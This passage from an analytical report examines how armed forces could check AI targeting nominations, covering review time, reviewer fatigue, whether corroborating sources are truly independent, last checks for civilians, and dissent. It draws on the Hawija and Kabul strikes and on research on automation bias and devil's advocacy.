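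Kahn and colleagues doubt press reports that Israeli reviewers had only seconds to decide. They also warn against worrying only about reviewers deferring to the algorithm. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Five more seconds with the screen might or might not have corrected their mistake.

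*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, notes that most evidence on how such advice influences people comes from one-off laboratory encounters. This is a serious gap for anyone setting a minimum review time, because reviewers' attention after a month may be very different from their attention on the first day.

### Fatigue, rare errors and caseload caps

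A caseload cap is meant to keep reviewers from becoming tired or overloaded. The strongest comparisons come from medical and security screening, where people also search long runs of cases for the few that matter.

Fatigue is not always the main problem. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2016) studied the scans of about 1.2 million women. In half the batches, the second reader worked through the cases in a different order, so that the two readers' lapses late in a batch would affect different women. The change made no significant difference to the number of cancers found. Mammogram readers are highly trained and work in batches of manageable size, so the result does not show that an analyst could work safely through a 12-hour wartime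 shift.

Rare errors are harder to catch. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Specialists also miss rare items more often. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of those cancers, but only 12 per cent when they later read all 100 cases together.

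A caseload cap does not change how rarely the software makes errors. If the software is wrong about one nomination in a hundred, an analyst limited to 24 nominations a shift would see a false one about every four shifts, after approving many genuine command posts. Better software could make the analyst more likely to miss it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies.

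Airports have partly solved the problem of keeping reviewers attentive. Their X-ray software inserts fake images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags, which makes threats less rare and shows which screeners miss them. European rules also normally limit a screener to 20 minutes of continuous image review before a break of at least 10 minutes. An army could similarly plant false nominations, provided that a reliable procedure removed them before anyone could strike.

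US federal rules allow a laboratory worker screening cervical slides to examine at most 100 in 24 hours, and proportionally fewer if the worker spends less than eight hours examining them, so no one can rush through the whole quota in the first hour. Laboratories must also set an individual limit for each worker, based on performance, and reassess it at least every six months. Rules for target review would do better to combine a daily cap, a limit on pace and a check of each reviewer's accuracy than to set a cap alone.

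The comparison with screening has limits. A baggage screener's colleagues can open a suspect bag, and a radiologist's missed cancer often comes to light later. But an analyst may never learn that a building was a taxi office, and the clue that would reveal it may not be on the screen. Target review also involves legal judgement, not just visual judgement. Nobody outside the armed forces knows how often wartime software is wrong. If it errs in one nomination out of ten, errors are not particularly rare, and overload may matter more than rarity.

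### An experiment to settle the dispute

The planted false nominations that would test whether approval comes too late could also test minimum review times and caseload caps. Trained analysts would review realistic folders over several weeks, under simulated pressure to finish, with known civilian buildings among the genuine targets. Researchers would randomly assign the analysts to three groups. The first would decide how long to look at each folder. The second would face a 20-minute lock on each folder. The third would have the same lock, but would also have to record their own conclusions and consult the original intercepts before seeing the score. Half of each group would have a cap of 24 folders a shift, and the other half would have no cap. Comparing the two locked groups would separate the effect of time from the effect of the required steps.

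Researchers would have to count both the false nominations that reviewers stopped and the genuine ones they refused, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

The trial would need to be large. To detect reliably a rise from 50 to 65 per cent in the share of false nominations caught, each side of the comparison would need about 170 false nominations, even if every decision were independent. If one nomination in ten were false, each side would need 1,700 folders, or about 70 shifts at 24 folders a shift. If one in a hundred were false, it would need 17,000 folders and about 700 shifts. Planting more false nominations would make the trial smaller, but errors would then be more common, and reviewers more alert, than in a real campaign. An army could reduce the cost by running the test within its ordinary training for a year or more.

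If the 20-minute lock alone caught more false nominations without many more wrong refusals, that would support a minimum review time, and a trial of different lengths could then help set it. If only the group with required work improved, a time rule would at best give analysts time to do that work. If no group improved, the result would favour the critics who think approval comes too late. If the analysts who set their own pace spent longer on the doubtful folders and caught just as many errors, the defenders of discretion would be right that a fixed minimum mostly adds delay.

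## Whether a second source is independent of the first

An analyst given more time to review a nomination still needs something to check it against. A corroboration rule has to specify how many sources are enough, which kinds count, who compares them, and whether that person sees the software's verdict first. The ICRC demands that users cross-check the software but leaves most of these questions open, including how many sources they need and the order in which people see the information.

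The supposed command post would pass a rule requiring different kinds of source, because the analyst already has satellite images, radio traffic and vehicle tracks. All three are accurate, but they fit a taxi office as well as a command post, and so would a drone photograph of the antennas. The analyst needs evidence that would look different if the building were a taxi office, such as the words spoken on the radio, a telephone directory, or where the cars go at night.

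New evidence can also lose its independence through the person who interprets it. A new recording of the radio traffic doesn't depend on the software, but an analyst who has already seen the score of 91 may mistake a street address for a code. In the drone-operator experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, most people gave up their own identification when a robot disagreed. One remedy is to ask a second analyst what the building is used for, and to have that analyst write down an answer before learning about the score or the suspected command post.

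### What agreement is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much depends on this. Suppose the software makes 100 nominations and 10 are wrong. A second source then confirms 95 per cent of the right ones. The value of its agreement depends on how many of the wrong ones it also confirms. The formula is:

P(wrong, given confirmed) = P(confirmed, given wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(confirmed)

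Suppose a source with its own origin confirms 20 per cent of the wrong nominations. The top of the fraction is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. The bottom adds the right nominations that the source confirms, 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, which makes 0.875. Dividing 0.02 by 0.875 gives about 2.3 per cent. If the source shares the software's error and confirms 90 per cent of the wrong nominations, the top becomes 0.09, the bottom 0.945, and the answer about 9.5 per cent. The same sums in numbers of targets are:

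| Out of 100 nominations | Separate source | Source that shares the error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ones confirmed | 10 × 0.20 = 2 | 10 × 0.90 = 9 |
| Right ones confirmed | 90 × 0.95 = 85.5 | 90 × 0.95 = 85.5 |
| All confirmed | 87.5 | 94.5 |
| Share of confirmed targets that are wrong | 2 ÷ 87.5 = 2.3% | 9 ÷ 94.5 = 9.5% |
| Right ones rejected | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Without any check, 10 per cent of targets would be wrong, so the source that shares the error has hardly helped. It also makes the force miss as many genuine targets as the separate source does. But a commander might prefer it, because it agrees with the software 94.5 times out of 100 instead of 87.5, and frequent agreement looks like proof that the software works.

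The 20 per cent has to be the rate at which the second source confirms the software's false nominations. A source might wrongly confirm only one in five ordinary buildings but nine in ten false nominations, because the software picked those buildings for their resemblance to command posts. Testing a source on a random sample of houses and shops would therefore understate how often it confirms the software's mistakes.

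Requiring more sources helps only if they have separate origins. If a third source is independent of the others and also confirms 95 per cent of right nominations and 20 per cent of wrong ones, it reduces the wrong nominations from two to an average of 0.4 and the right ones from 85.5 to about 81.2. About 0.5 per cent of the targets that pass both checks are then wrong, although the force has lost nearly nine genuine targets in all. A third source that repeats the second changes none of these figures, even though the folder then lists three sources.

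These rates are invented, and real checks probably lie between the two cases. If half the software's errors were of a kind the second source also makes, that source would confirm 5.5 of the 10 wrong nominations, and about 6 per cent of confirmed targets would be wrong.

### How fused data hides a common origin

Data fusion combines several streams of information into one picture or score. It can be very useful when each stream is too weak to rely on by itself. Wolf gives an example with ten features that each correlate only weakly with membership of an armed group. Someone with one feature is barely more likely than anyone else to be a member, but someone with all ten might have a 90 per cent chance of being one. The features are proxies. Being in a messaging group with a known militant does not make a person a lawful target, whereas carrying munitions for an armed group could.

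Several features taken from one record can have a single cause. If a man buys a second-hand phone that a fighter used to own, the phone's record may show a recent change of user, a new home address and membership of a militant's messaging group. These resemble three of the features that Israel used to pick out suspected fighters, according to press reports cited by Wolf. An analyst may count them as three reasons for suspicion, although all three come from the sale of the phone.

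Suppose the man had a 10 per cent chance of being a fighter before anyone looked at the phone, or odds of 1 to 9, and that each indicator triples the odds. Three independent indicators would multiply the odds by 27, to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If all three reflect the same sale, the odds should triple only once, to 1 to 3, or 25 per cent.

Well-trained software may avoid this mistake because it can learn from its training data that the three indicators tend to appear together, and give them less combined weight. An analyst who reads the list of indicators beside the score has no such correction. If the phone record is wrong, all three indicators are wrong and neither method helps.

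Databases cause a similar problem. If one command copies another's entry for a building, a search will find the building in two places, but the second entry is no more reliable than the first. The copy can also keep an error after someone has corrected the original. Corrections can also fail to arrive, as with the analyst's note that never reached the targeting database at Minab.

Allies can also give each other false confirmation. One country passes a report to a second, which rewrites it and sends it to a third. When the third country's version reaches the first, it looks like confirmation. Intelligence staffs call this circular reporting. Each country is acting in good faith, but the loop is hard to spot because the rewritten report usually leaves out where the information came from, to protect sources.

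### Evidence the software has not used

Wolf's article, which is about precautions beyond giving the human operator more time, argues for taking them at every stage, partly because a careless decision at one stage can undo a careful decision at another. A staff might gather excellent evidence that a factory is a military objective, then order the attack from so high that the pilots bomb a similar factory nearby. Similarly, corroborating that a man is a fighter with two good sources does not confirm that he is the person carrying the phone that the force is tracking.

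He would have armed forces first measure how often the software wrongly nominates civilians, because otherwise they can't tell how much good a further precaution would do. They also have to choose how closely a candidate must match the software's pattern. In his example, 99 per cent of the people who match it fully are genuine targets, but only half of all genuine targets match it fully. Accepting a 90 per cent match would find more genuine targets but also wrongly nominate more civilians.

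Wolf distinguishes two ways for a human to check the software's result. In the first, which he calls a plausibility test, the reviewer goes back over the data the software used and asks whether the result looks right. He thinks few reviewers could retrace the whole calculation, especially in the time that military operations allow. In the second, the reviewer applies a feature the software has not used. This method is much closer to real corroboration, and it suggests a rule that evidence already used to calculate the score does not count as a second source.

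New evidence may not reduce the share of wrong targets. Wolf's example of an added feature is the reported check that people nominated by Lavender were male. If the software had not already used sex, the check would add information and catch a woman nominated by mistake. But if all 10 wrong nominations in the worked example were men, they would all pass, and the share of wrong targets would stay at 10 per cent.

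Wolf argues that whether the law requires a further source depends on feasibility. He judges feasibility by weighing the civilians a precaution would save against its military drawbacks, including slower work and missed genuine targets. If 10 in 100 nominations are wrong, the separate source in the table prevents 8 wrong strikes but loses 4.5 genuine targets. If only one in 100 is wrong, it prevents 0.8 wrong strikes and loses about 5 genuine targets. On Wolf's reading, the legal case for checking nominations therefore weakens as the software becomes more accurate.

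That is reasonable if the force knows its error rate. A force that has never measured the rate could assume a low one and conclude that corroboration is not feasible. Wolf partly answers this problem by treating measurement as a precaution, but that precaution, too, is required only when feasible. Advocates of fixed minimum checks therefore have a good argument for requiring a second source until the force can show its error rate. Wolf does not propose a fixed rule, and he accepts that precautions cannot prevent all harm to civilians.

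### Hawija, 2015

Shortly before midnight on 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, Iraq, where Islamic State made vehicle bombs. The explosives stored there blew up and wrecked much of the surrounding area. At least 70 civilians died, according to the Dutch commission of inquiry into the strike (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026). The Dutch role became public only in 2019.

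Staff had been working on the target since December 2014. U.S. Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015), the American military's own inquiry, describes the final approvals. A working group approved the target for further development on 28 May. The next day, a board validated it at three in the afternoon, and the American commander of the coalition approved the strike at six. The CIA had concurred during vetting, citing four human sources for the site's likely link to Islamic State, and had noted that there were homes next to it. Specialists in home-made bombs thought the warehouses, which had drive-through access, were suitable for building vehicle bombs.

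These sources were right that it was a bomb factory. The released version of the inquiry does not show whether the four people had learned this separately, and it does not mention any targeting software. The Dutch commission's main conclusion is that the intelligence services had missed a large quantity of explosives inside, and that this lack of intelligence led to the deaths. More sources on who used the warehouses would not have filled that gap.

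The collateral damage estimate (CDE) did not fill this gap either. American instructions said that nobody could consistently predict damage from secondary explosions, so the method left them out and told commanders to keep the risk in mind. The Intercept (2022), an American news outlet, quotes an email in the Pentagon's files whose author said that his targeteers had spent hours reworking the target "just to make the CDE 'executable'", but insisted that the estimate had been accurate. The U.S. Army Central investigator defended the strike as lawful and pointed to 13 other recent attacks on bomb factories, none of which would have led planners to expect such a blast. Those attacks showed what usually happened at bomb factories, but gave no information about the stock in this one.

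The commission thinks the military should have known that people lived as well as worked in the industrial zone, where displaced families had also found shelter. It concludes that the American commander knowingly took a risk because he gave great weight to stopping the vehicle bombs, which often killed many civilians in Iraq.

The commission found that the Dutch relied on trust in American intelligence when they checked whether strikes were lawful, which limited the value of their approval as a second check. The Dutch red card holder, the officer who could refuse a strike, had no Dutch intelligence officer or legal adviser with him at the air operations centre in Qatar, although the Americans had told the Netherlands which specialists they expected allies to send. The United States shared its underlying intelligence only with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In October 2014 a Dutch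 officer in Qatar reported that he had to take a strike's collateral damage calculations on trust because he was not allowed to see them.

This corresponds to the source in the worked example that repeats the one before it, because two countries had approved the strike on one country's evidence. The Dutch officers did contribute by having the attack moved from nine in the evening to around midnight, when they expected fewer people on the streets. The commission called this careful, but it was a precaution about timing that didn't require access to the intelligence.

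It is unclear how much a better Dutch check would have changed. The commission said that the right staff could have assessed the American intelligence more carefully. The Dutch cabinet's formal reply, *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025), points out that the commission did not find that the outcome would have been different. An intelligence officer reading the American folder would have found the same four sources and no mention of the quantity of explosives. But the officer might have asked how anyone knew what was in the warehouses, and the answer might have led the Dutch to refuse.

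Independence would also have required more money, staff and time. Dutch military intelligence warned the head of the armed forces in October 2014 that Dutch staff could not see the data behind American targets. Its proposals for a stronger position in Iraq called for dozens of extra full-time posts, several million euros, and nine months to a year to place the right people. The government had already promised parliament a cap on troop numbers, and moving staff would have weakened other missions. Dutch intelligence officers joined the coalition's target development work only in 2016.

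The cabinet now promises a national approval team for relevant missions, with at least legal and intelligence expertise. The team must give permission for each Dutch strike, whereas the red card holder could only stop one. This is an improvement because silence no longer counts as consent. However, the team's place in the process still depends on what allies will allow, and the cabinet regards some reliance on their intelligence as unavoidable. When the team reviews an American target folder, its expertise does not give it a second source of evidence. The cabinet is also investing in Dutch reconnaissance and satellites, which could sometimes supply separate evidence.

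### A record that would show a real second source

A staff could show that its corroboration was real by recording a few facts about each piece of evidence when it enters the folder.

| What staff record | What it could expose |
|---|---|
| The sensor, document or person that first produced the information | One phone record behind several indicators |
| Everyone who passed it on | An ally's report that repeats the force's own |
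| The date of collection, and of any later check | An old entry copied into a newer database |
| The exact claim it supports | Four sources on who uses a building and none on what it contains |
| Whether the software has already used it | A reviewer rereading the machine's data |
| The second analyst's conclusion, and when that analyst first saw the score | A reading of the evidence shaped by the score |

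An inspector could then remove one original source at a time and check whether the case still stands. If removing a single phone record leaves nothing to connect a man with an armed group, the case against him has only one source, however many entries the file contains. If the software cannot list the records behind a score, staff cannot show that other evidence is independent of it, so they would need evidence of a kind the software never receives.

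Allies will not hand over the names of their informants, but they could give each origin a fixed code. Two reports with the same code would count as one source. Two agencies might still be paying the same informant under different codes, so somebody cleared to see both lists of names would have to compare them.

Even independent sources can be out of date. Two separate reports that a building was a headquarters in March do not confirm that it was still one in June. According to Just Security, the recommendations to the Dutch defence ministry include having planners assess the time between the last intelligence update and the use of weapons.

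Even with a complete record, an army could not tell how often a source wrongly confirms the software's mistakes. To measure this, it would need cases where it already knows the answer, which it could create by planting false nominations that imitate the software's typical errors.

An outside inspector would need a copy of the record of sources from the day of the approval, because a record kept only by the ministry that carried out the strike could go missing. This happened to the video that an F-16 took over Hawija on the morning after the strike. The Dutch commission asked for it repeatedly, and the defence ministry replied in 2022 that the footage had not been worth keeping and had been recorded over. It turned up in March 2025, two months after the commission published its report, and had been in the ministry's searchable archive since the previous November.

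## Whether a last check for civilians stops wrong strikes

A last look checks who is near a target now, which no record of sources can show. Corroboration mostly concerns what the target is. Even if two good sources had confirmed that the building in the invented case was a command post, a family could still walk past it as the missile arrived.

### How a last look works

A thorough last check begins hours before the strike. Aircraft take turns watching the site while analysts note who comes and goes, and when. Armed forces call this record a pattern of life, and staff can use it to choose a time when the site's yard is usually empty. Just before the weapon's release, the camera operator searches the yard, roof, doorways and nearby streets. Someone should keep watching while the weapon is in flight.

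In the final sweep, a wider view shows less detail. If the video is 1,920 pixels wide, a common high-definition width, and covers 100 metres of ground, each pixel covers about 5 centimetres. An adult seen from directly overhead, with shoulders half a metre wide, is then about ten pixels across. Zooming out to 300 metres, enough to include the clinic, shrinks the adult to three pixels and a child to two.

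Someone must also have the authority to stop a strike. Additional Protocol I does not specify who must cancel an attack when a mistake becomes apparent. A force could let anyone watching the video stop the strike with one word, which is fast but will sometimes stop a lawful attack. It could instead reserve the decision for the commander who approved the strike, but then the observer has to reach that commander within seconds.

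The weapon determines how late a crew can call off a strike. The Hellfire missile that American drones carry usually homes on a spot of laser light, so the crew can steer it away by moving the spot. Crews normally cannot redirect a bomb that flies to satellite coordinates after they release it. Even when a crew can divert a missile, a crowded district may have no empty ground within reach.

A cruise missile fired at a fixed address leaves more time for a last check, but there may be nobody watching the target. At about 15 kilometres a minute, a missile launched from 750 kilometres away takes 50 minutes to arrive. Newer American Tomahawks can receive instructions by satellite in flight, so a force could in principle call one off long after launch. It would need a drone or a person watching the address, and a quick link to whoever controls the missile. Otherwise the last check relies on the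 final photograph taken before launch, which may be a day old.

### How an estimate goes out of date

If civilians arrive at the supposed command post at random, one an hour on average, the chance that at least one has arrived since the last count is 1 − e^(−*t*), where *t* is the number of hours since that count.

| Time since the last count | Chance that someone has arrived |
|---|---|
| 21 seconds | 0.6% |
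| 2 minutes | 3.3% |
| 50 minutes | 57% |
| 6 hours | 99.8% |

In Gaza the interval has reportedly lasted hours in some cases. People arrive less regularly than the formula assumes, because they come home together in the evening or crowd into a cellar when bombing starts. They also leave, so an old estimate can be too high or too low.

A recent count can also be wrong, because cameras, including thermal ones, show only people in the open. At night the streets may be empty because everyone is at home, so a strike timed to spare passers-by, like the one at Hawija, can put residents at greater risk. The New York Times reported that in July 2016, at about three in the morning, American forces bombed what they believed were Islamic State staging areas near the Syrian village of Tokhar and hit houses.

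An area may be called "clear of civilians" even though observers could not see it well. Before an American strike at Baghuz in Syria in 2019, the nearest American special forces reported that they could observe no civilians, according to Central Command. Just Security asks whether they could see that no civilians were there or were not in a position to see.

Staff who can't see indoors may estimate the number of residents from mobile phone data or average occupancy. If 24 people normally live in each of four buildings, and three-quarters of the phones in the district have gone silent since an evacuation warning, staff might assume that six people remain in each building. But if those who stayed have all moved into the one building with a cellar, it holds 24 people and the others are empty. The estimate is then wrong for every building, even though the district total is right. Flat batteries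 or a damaged phone mast would also look like an evacuation, and small children don't carry phones.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

The best-documented failure of a last check for civilians is the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who were directly involved in it. His report is classified, but the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises it ("CIVCAS" means civilian casualties). A lawsuit by The New York Times later forced the release of video and part of an earlier military inquiry.

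Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, where American forces were evacuating people. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, later gave the timeline in a briefing (CENTCOM, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, some of them conflicting. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that the military linked to Islamic State's Afghan branch when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 in the morning.

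The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The strike cell, the team in Qatar that ran the attack, followed him for eight hours. Two articles show how the cell interpreted his ordinary working day: Khan's report for the Times on the earlier inquiry, *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (2023), and the account of the footage by Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (2022).

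| What the cell saw | How the cell read it | The likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A stop at a compound | A visit to an Islamic State safe house | A visit to the home of Ahmadi's boss |
| A black bag | A bomb, because the airport bomber had carried a similar bag | The boss's laptop |
| Men carefully loading containers | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's family |
| An erratic route | An attempt to avoid surveillance | Errands and lifts for colleagues |
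| A man at the courtyard gate | A fellow plotter | Ahmadi's cousin |
| A large fireball after the strike | Proof of a bomb in the car | A propane tank |

Said told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the intelligence probably did not break down, and that the error lay in linking it to that house and that car. Watching for longer gave the cell more innocent behaviour to misread. McKenzie insisted that it "was not a rushed strike", but also said that his forces had no time to develop a pattern of life. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, the cell did not recognise that one of Ahmadi's stops was the aid organisation's office.

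At 4:51 p.m. the Corolla reached a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. The cell had reasons to fire then, since the car had stopped and the cell thought the walls would protect people in the street. One witness told the earlier inquiry that by then new intelligence suggested the airport attack would not come until the next day. But the cell feared losing the car. Janes reported that General Chris Donahue, the ground commander at the airport, approved the launch. The crew had set the missile to explode inside the car, and it struck at 4:53.

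The courtyard was home to four related families. The video shows a blurred short figure beside a taller one about two and a half minutes before the explosion. Said found that a child was visible two minutes before launch, and later said that four adults and two children were visible nine seconds before launch, according to Just Security. A shudder in the other drone's picture suggests that the missile was launched about 21 seconds before impact. The strike cell had reported only two people, both adult men.

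The children were hard to see. Trees and an overhang blocked part of the view, according to a declassified passage quoted by Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian deaths. The drone with the better angle had poorer image quality, and the cell could hardly judge anyone's height from overhead.

Expecting an attack also made it harder to recognize civilians. One official told the earlier inquiry that someone running in the courtyard had helped convince him that it was a staging area for an attack. Relatives say that children ran out to greet Ahmadi, so the person the official saw may have been one of them.

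A CIA drone was also watching. The agency warned that children might be in the car, but only after launch and seconds before impact, according to Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*. Even if the warning had been relayed instantly, the crew would have had very little time to divert the missile, and the video shows other children on the street outside the walls. Communication within the military's own operation was also poor, because the support teams could add context only by typing in a secure chat.

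Said told Stars and Stripes (2021) that the child was "100% not obvious" and that an observer would have had to be looking for one. He found no breach of the law and thought the cell's conclusions were not unreasonable given the information it had. Just Security calls this reading remarkably generous, since critics had complained for two decades that American air strikes killed children, and asks why nobody trained to look for them was present. Just Security has the better argument, because the purpose of a last look is to find children who are not obvious. Said's defence does show that the person looking should have no other job, because the cell was tracking several vehicles that day.

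He made three recommendations for urgent defensive strikes in cities. The first was to add procedures against confirmation bias, including a red team member in the strike cell to question its conclusions. The second was to share information with everyone involved, including supporting units elsewhere. The third was to review how strike cells check for civilians before a launch, and it is the only one directly about the last check. The public summary does not set a minimum time for the check or say who should carry it out.

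### Two errors that need different checks

If the cell had noticed the child, it would most likely have considered a fuller assessment of the target, according to NZ Herald. A fuller assessment might have saved all ten people. But the cell might instead have waited until the children went indoors and then killed Ahmadi alone, still believing he was a bomber. An official who described the review to the Associated Press said that better communication might have raised more doubts without preventing the strike (Baldor, *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*).

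The strike combined two errors. One was failing to see civilians near the target, which a last look is meant to catch. This error can happen even when the target is correctly identified. In July 2015, an American strike in Syria on Muhsin al-Fadhli, the leader of an al-Qaeda group, probably injured two civilians on a motorcycle, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A wide enough view of the road might have led the crew to wait a few seconds.

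The other error was mistaking a civilian for a target, and longer observation may not correct it. In December 2016, coalition forces watched a building in the Syrian city of Raqqa for six hours, wrongly concluded that the people there were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests, and launched a strike that killed at least seven civilians. In May 2017, forces struck a vehicle because of its speed and killed two people, both children. Airwars found both cases in declassified American files.

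Better equipment can help with errors of perception, and a large screen and a second viewer cost little compared with a missile. In Ramadi in 2015, observers thought a person was dragging "an unknown heavy object", but it was a child. Reviewers recognised the smaller figure when they watched the video on a 62-inch screen.

In the case of the taxi office mistaken for a brigade headquarters, the observer's instructions matter more than the picture. Suppose the camera shows a woman with shopping bags getting into one of the cars. An observer checking only for bystanders would wait for her to leave and then clear the strike. An observer who was also asked what the building is for might see her as a sign that it isn't a headquarters. The first observer would also take the drivers for soldiers, so finding no bystanders could make everyone more confident in the mistaken identification.

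### How often last looks stop strikes

No armed force appears to publish a regular count of strikes stopped by a last check. Some individual cases are public, like Cantwell's account of holding back over an Afghan town, but people tend to report the ones that reflect well on them. The coalition against Islamic State published monthly figures, and its headquarters counted 34,956 strikes from August 2014 to January 2021 and at least 1,410 civilians killed by coalition actions (CJTF-OIR, 2021). These headline figures don't include strikes that crews called off. The Dutch government has released a database of every weapon its F-16s used in the campaign, but it doesn't record when a pilot decided not to drop one.

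The number of failures is disputed. The coalition's figures amount to about one civilian death for every 25 strikes, while Airwars counts at least 8,198 civilian deaths, or roughly one for every four strikes. Part of the gap may come from how the coalition investigated. According to CENTCOM, it could not always interview witnesses or visit the site, and relied on interviews with the personnel involved and on available video. If the camera missed a family indoors before the strike, the review could easily miss them too.

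A count of aborted strikes would not be enough by itself to show how well a last check works, because it leaves out the strikes that went ahead with civilians present. Suppose two forces each plan 1,000 strikes and each call off 80 because of civilians. If unexpected civilians were present at 100 of the first force's sites and 400 of the second's, the first force went ahead with 20 of those strikes and the second with 320.

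To tell the two apart, a force would have to log every planned strike that reached the last look, including the ones it abandoned. The log would record the times of the last count, the release and the impact, what the observer reported, who could call a halt and whether anyone did. It would also have to record what happened to abandoned targets, since waiting ten minutes and then striking an empty yard is a different outcome from leaving a taxi office standing.

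Researchers could use archived video to test how well observers spot civilians. Said's reviewers knew that children had died in the courtyard, which makes a blurred short figure easier to recognise. New observers who do not know the outcomes could watch footage at normal speed, from strikes that harmed civilians and strikes that did not, and say when they would stop the attack. Some would only look for civilians, while the others would also do the usual tasks. Researchers could then count the civilians each group missed and the strikes it stopped needlessly.

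This works only if the footage survives. The Times asked for about eight hours of Kabul video and received about 25 minutes, and it is unclear what happened to the rest. Video also cannot show people who were never on camera, or prove that a man was a fighter. To establish those facts, investigators would have to visit a random sample of strike sites, including those where nobody had complained, and find out who had been there.

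## Whether dissent channels and red teams change decisions

After the Kabul strike, the Air Force's inspector general advised putting a red team member in the strike cell. This assumes that someone assigned to object will change what the others decide, which depends on who objects and what the commander has to do in response. Armed forces have four main ways to build disagreement into a decision, shown here for the hypothetical command post.

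| Design | Who objects | What the commander can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned critic | An officer with orders to argue that the building is something else | Listen and strike |
| Open route for objections | An analyst who really suspects a taxi firm | Strike, once somebody has answered or recorded the objection |
| Veto | An ally that refuses to let its aircraft carry out the strike | Find another country's aircraft |
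| Review of the whole list | A team that checks a sample of everything the software nominated | Strike, unless a rule halts the list |

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The American psychologist Charlan Nemeth has compared people who disagree out of conviction with people who are told to disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant read arguments that seemed to come from the rest of the group but had been written beforehand by the researchers. Two of the other members shared the participant's preference for a low award. The third either agreed, argued sincerely for a high award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter used identical arguments, so any difference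 in the participants' thinking came from what they believed about the dissenter's motives.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. They then tested whether it helped to know the advocate's real opinion. In one version that opinion matched the assigned one, in another it was the opposite, and in a third nobody knew it. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than all three, judged by the number and quality of their solutions.

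Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. German psychologists studied this bias among 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies, and found that real differences of opinion within a group reduced it more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

Dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006) reports an experiment in which 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates, with each member holding only part of the information needed to identify the best one. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference almost never found the best candidate. Groups that began by disagreeing did better, even when nobody had started with the right answer, because they discussed more of what each member knew. Information is often divided among target staff in a similar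 way, with one analyst holding the intercepts, another holding the vehicle tracks, and a third who may know the town.

Other research is more favourable to assigned critics. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, add that groups using either a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry, a debate between two plans built on opposite assumptions, do better than groups that simply follow expert advice. An assigned critic is therefore probably better than none. This is compatible with Nemeth's results, because Schwenk compared the devil's advocate with no dissent and Nemeth compared it with sincere dissent.

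Formal dissent takes time. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish. Disagreement may also hurt performance. In a meta-analysis of working teams, De Dreu and Weingart found that teams with more conflict about the task tended to perform worse, although this may be because failing teams argue more.

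Nemeth explains in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that an assigned critic is weak because you cannot really argue with somebody who is pretending. A commander also has a sound statistical reason to discount an assigned critic's objections. Suppose 10 of 100 nominations are wrong. A critic who has to object to all 100 will be right 10 times, so the commander learns nothing about a particular building from an objection to it. An analyst who objects only when in doubt might object to 4 of the 10 wrong nominations and 4 of the 90 right ones. Half of those objections are justified, so each should raise the commander's estimate of the chance of error from 10 to 50 per cent.

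An assigned critic can be more persuasive by presenting a fact instead of an argument. "It could be a taxi office" applies to any building with antennas, and a commander who hears it every morning will stop listening. A telephone directory that lists a taxi firm at that address is equally persuasive whether the critic is assigned or sincere.

### The Israeli unit that argues the opposite

Since 1974, Israeli military intelligence has had a Department of Control to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches. According to the news magazine Al Majalla, military intelligence set up the department on the advice of a commission of inquiry, after misreading the intentions of the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, before Egypt and Syria attacked on Yom Kippur in 1973. The department's nickname is Ifcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is true".

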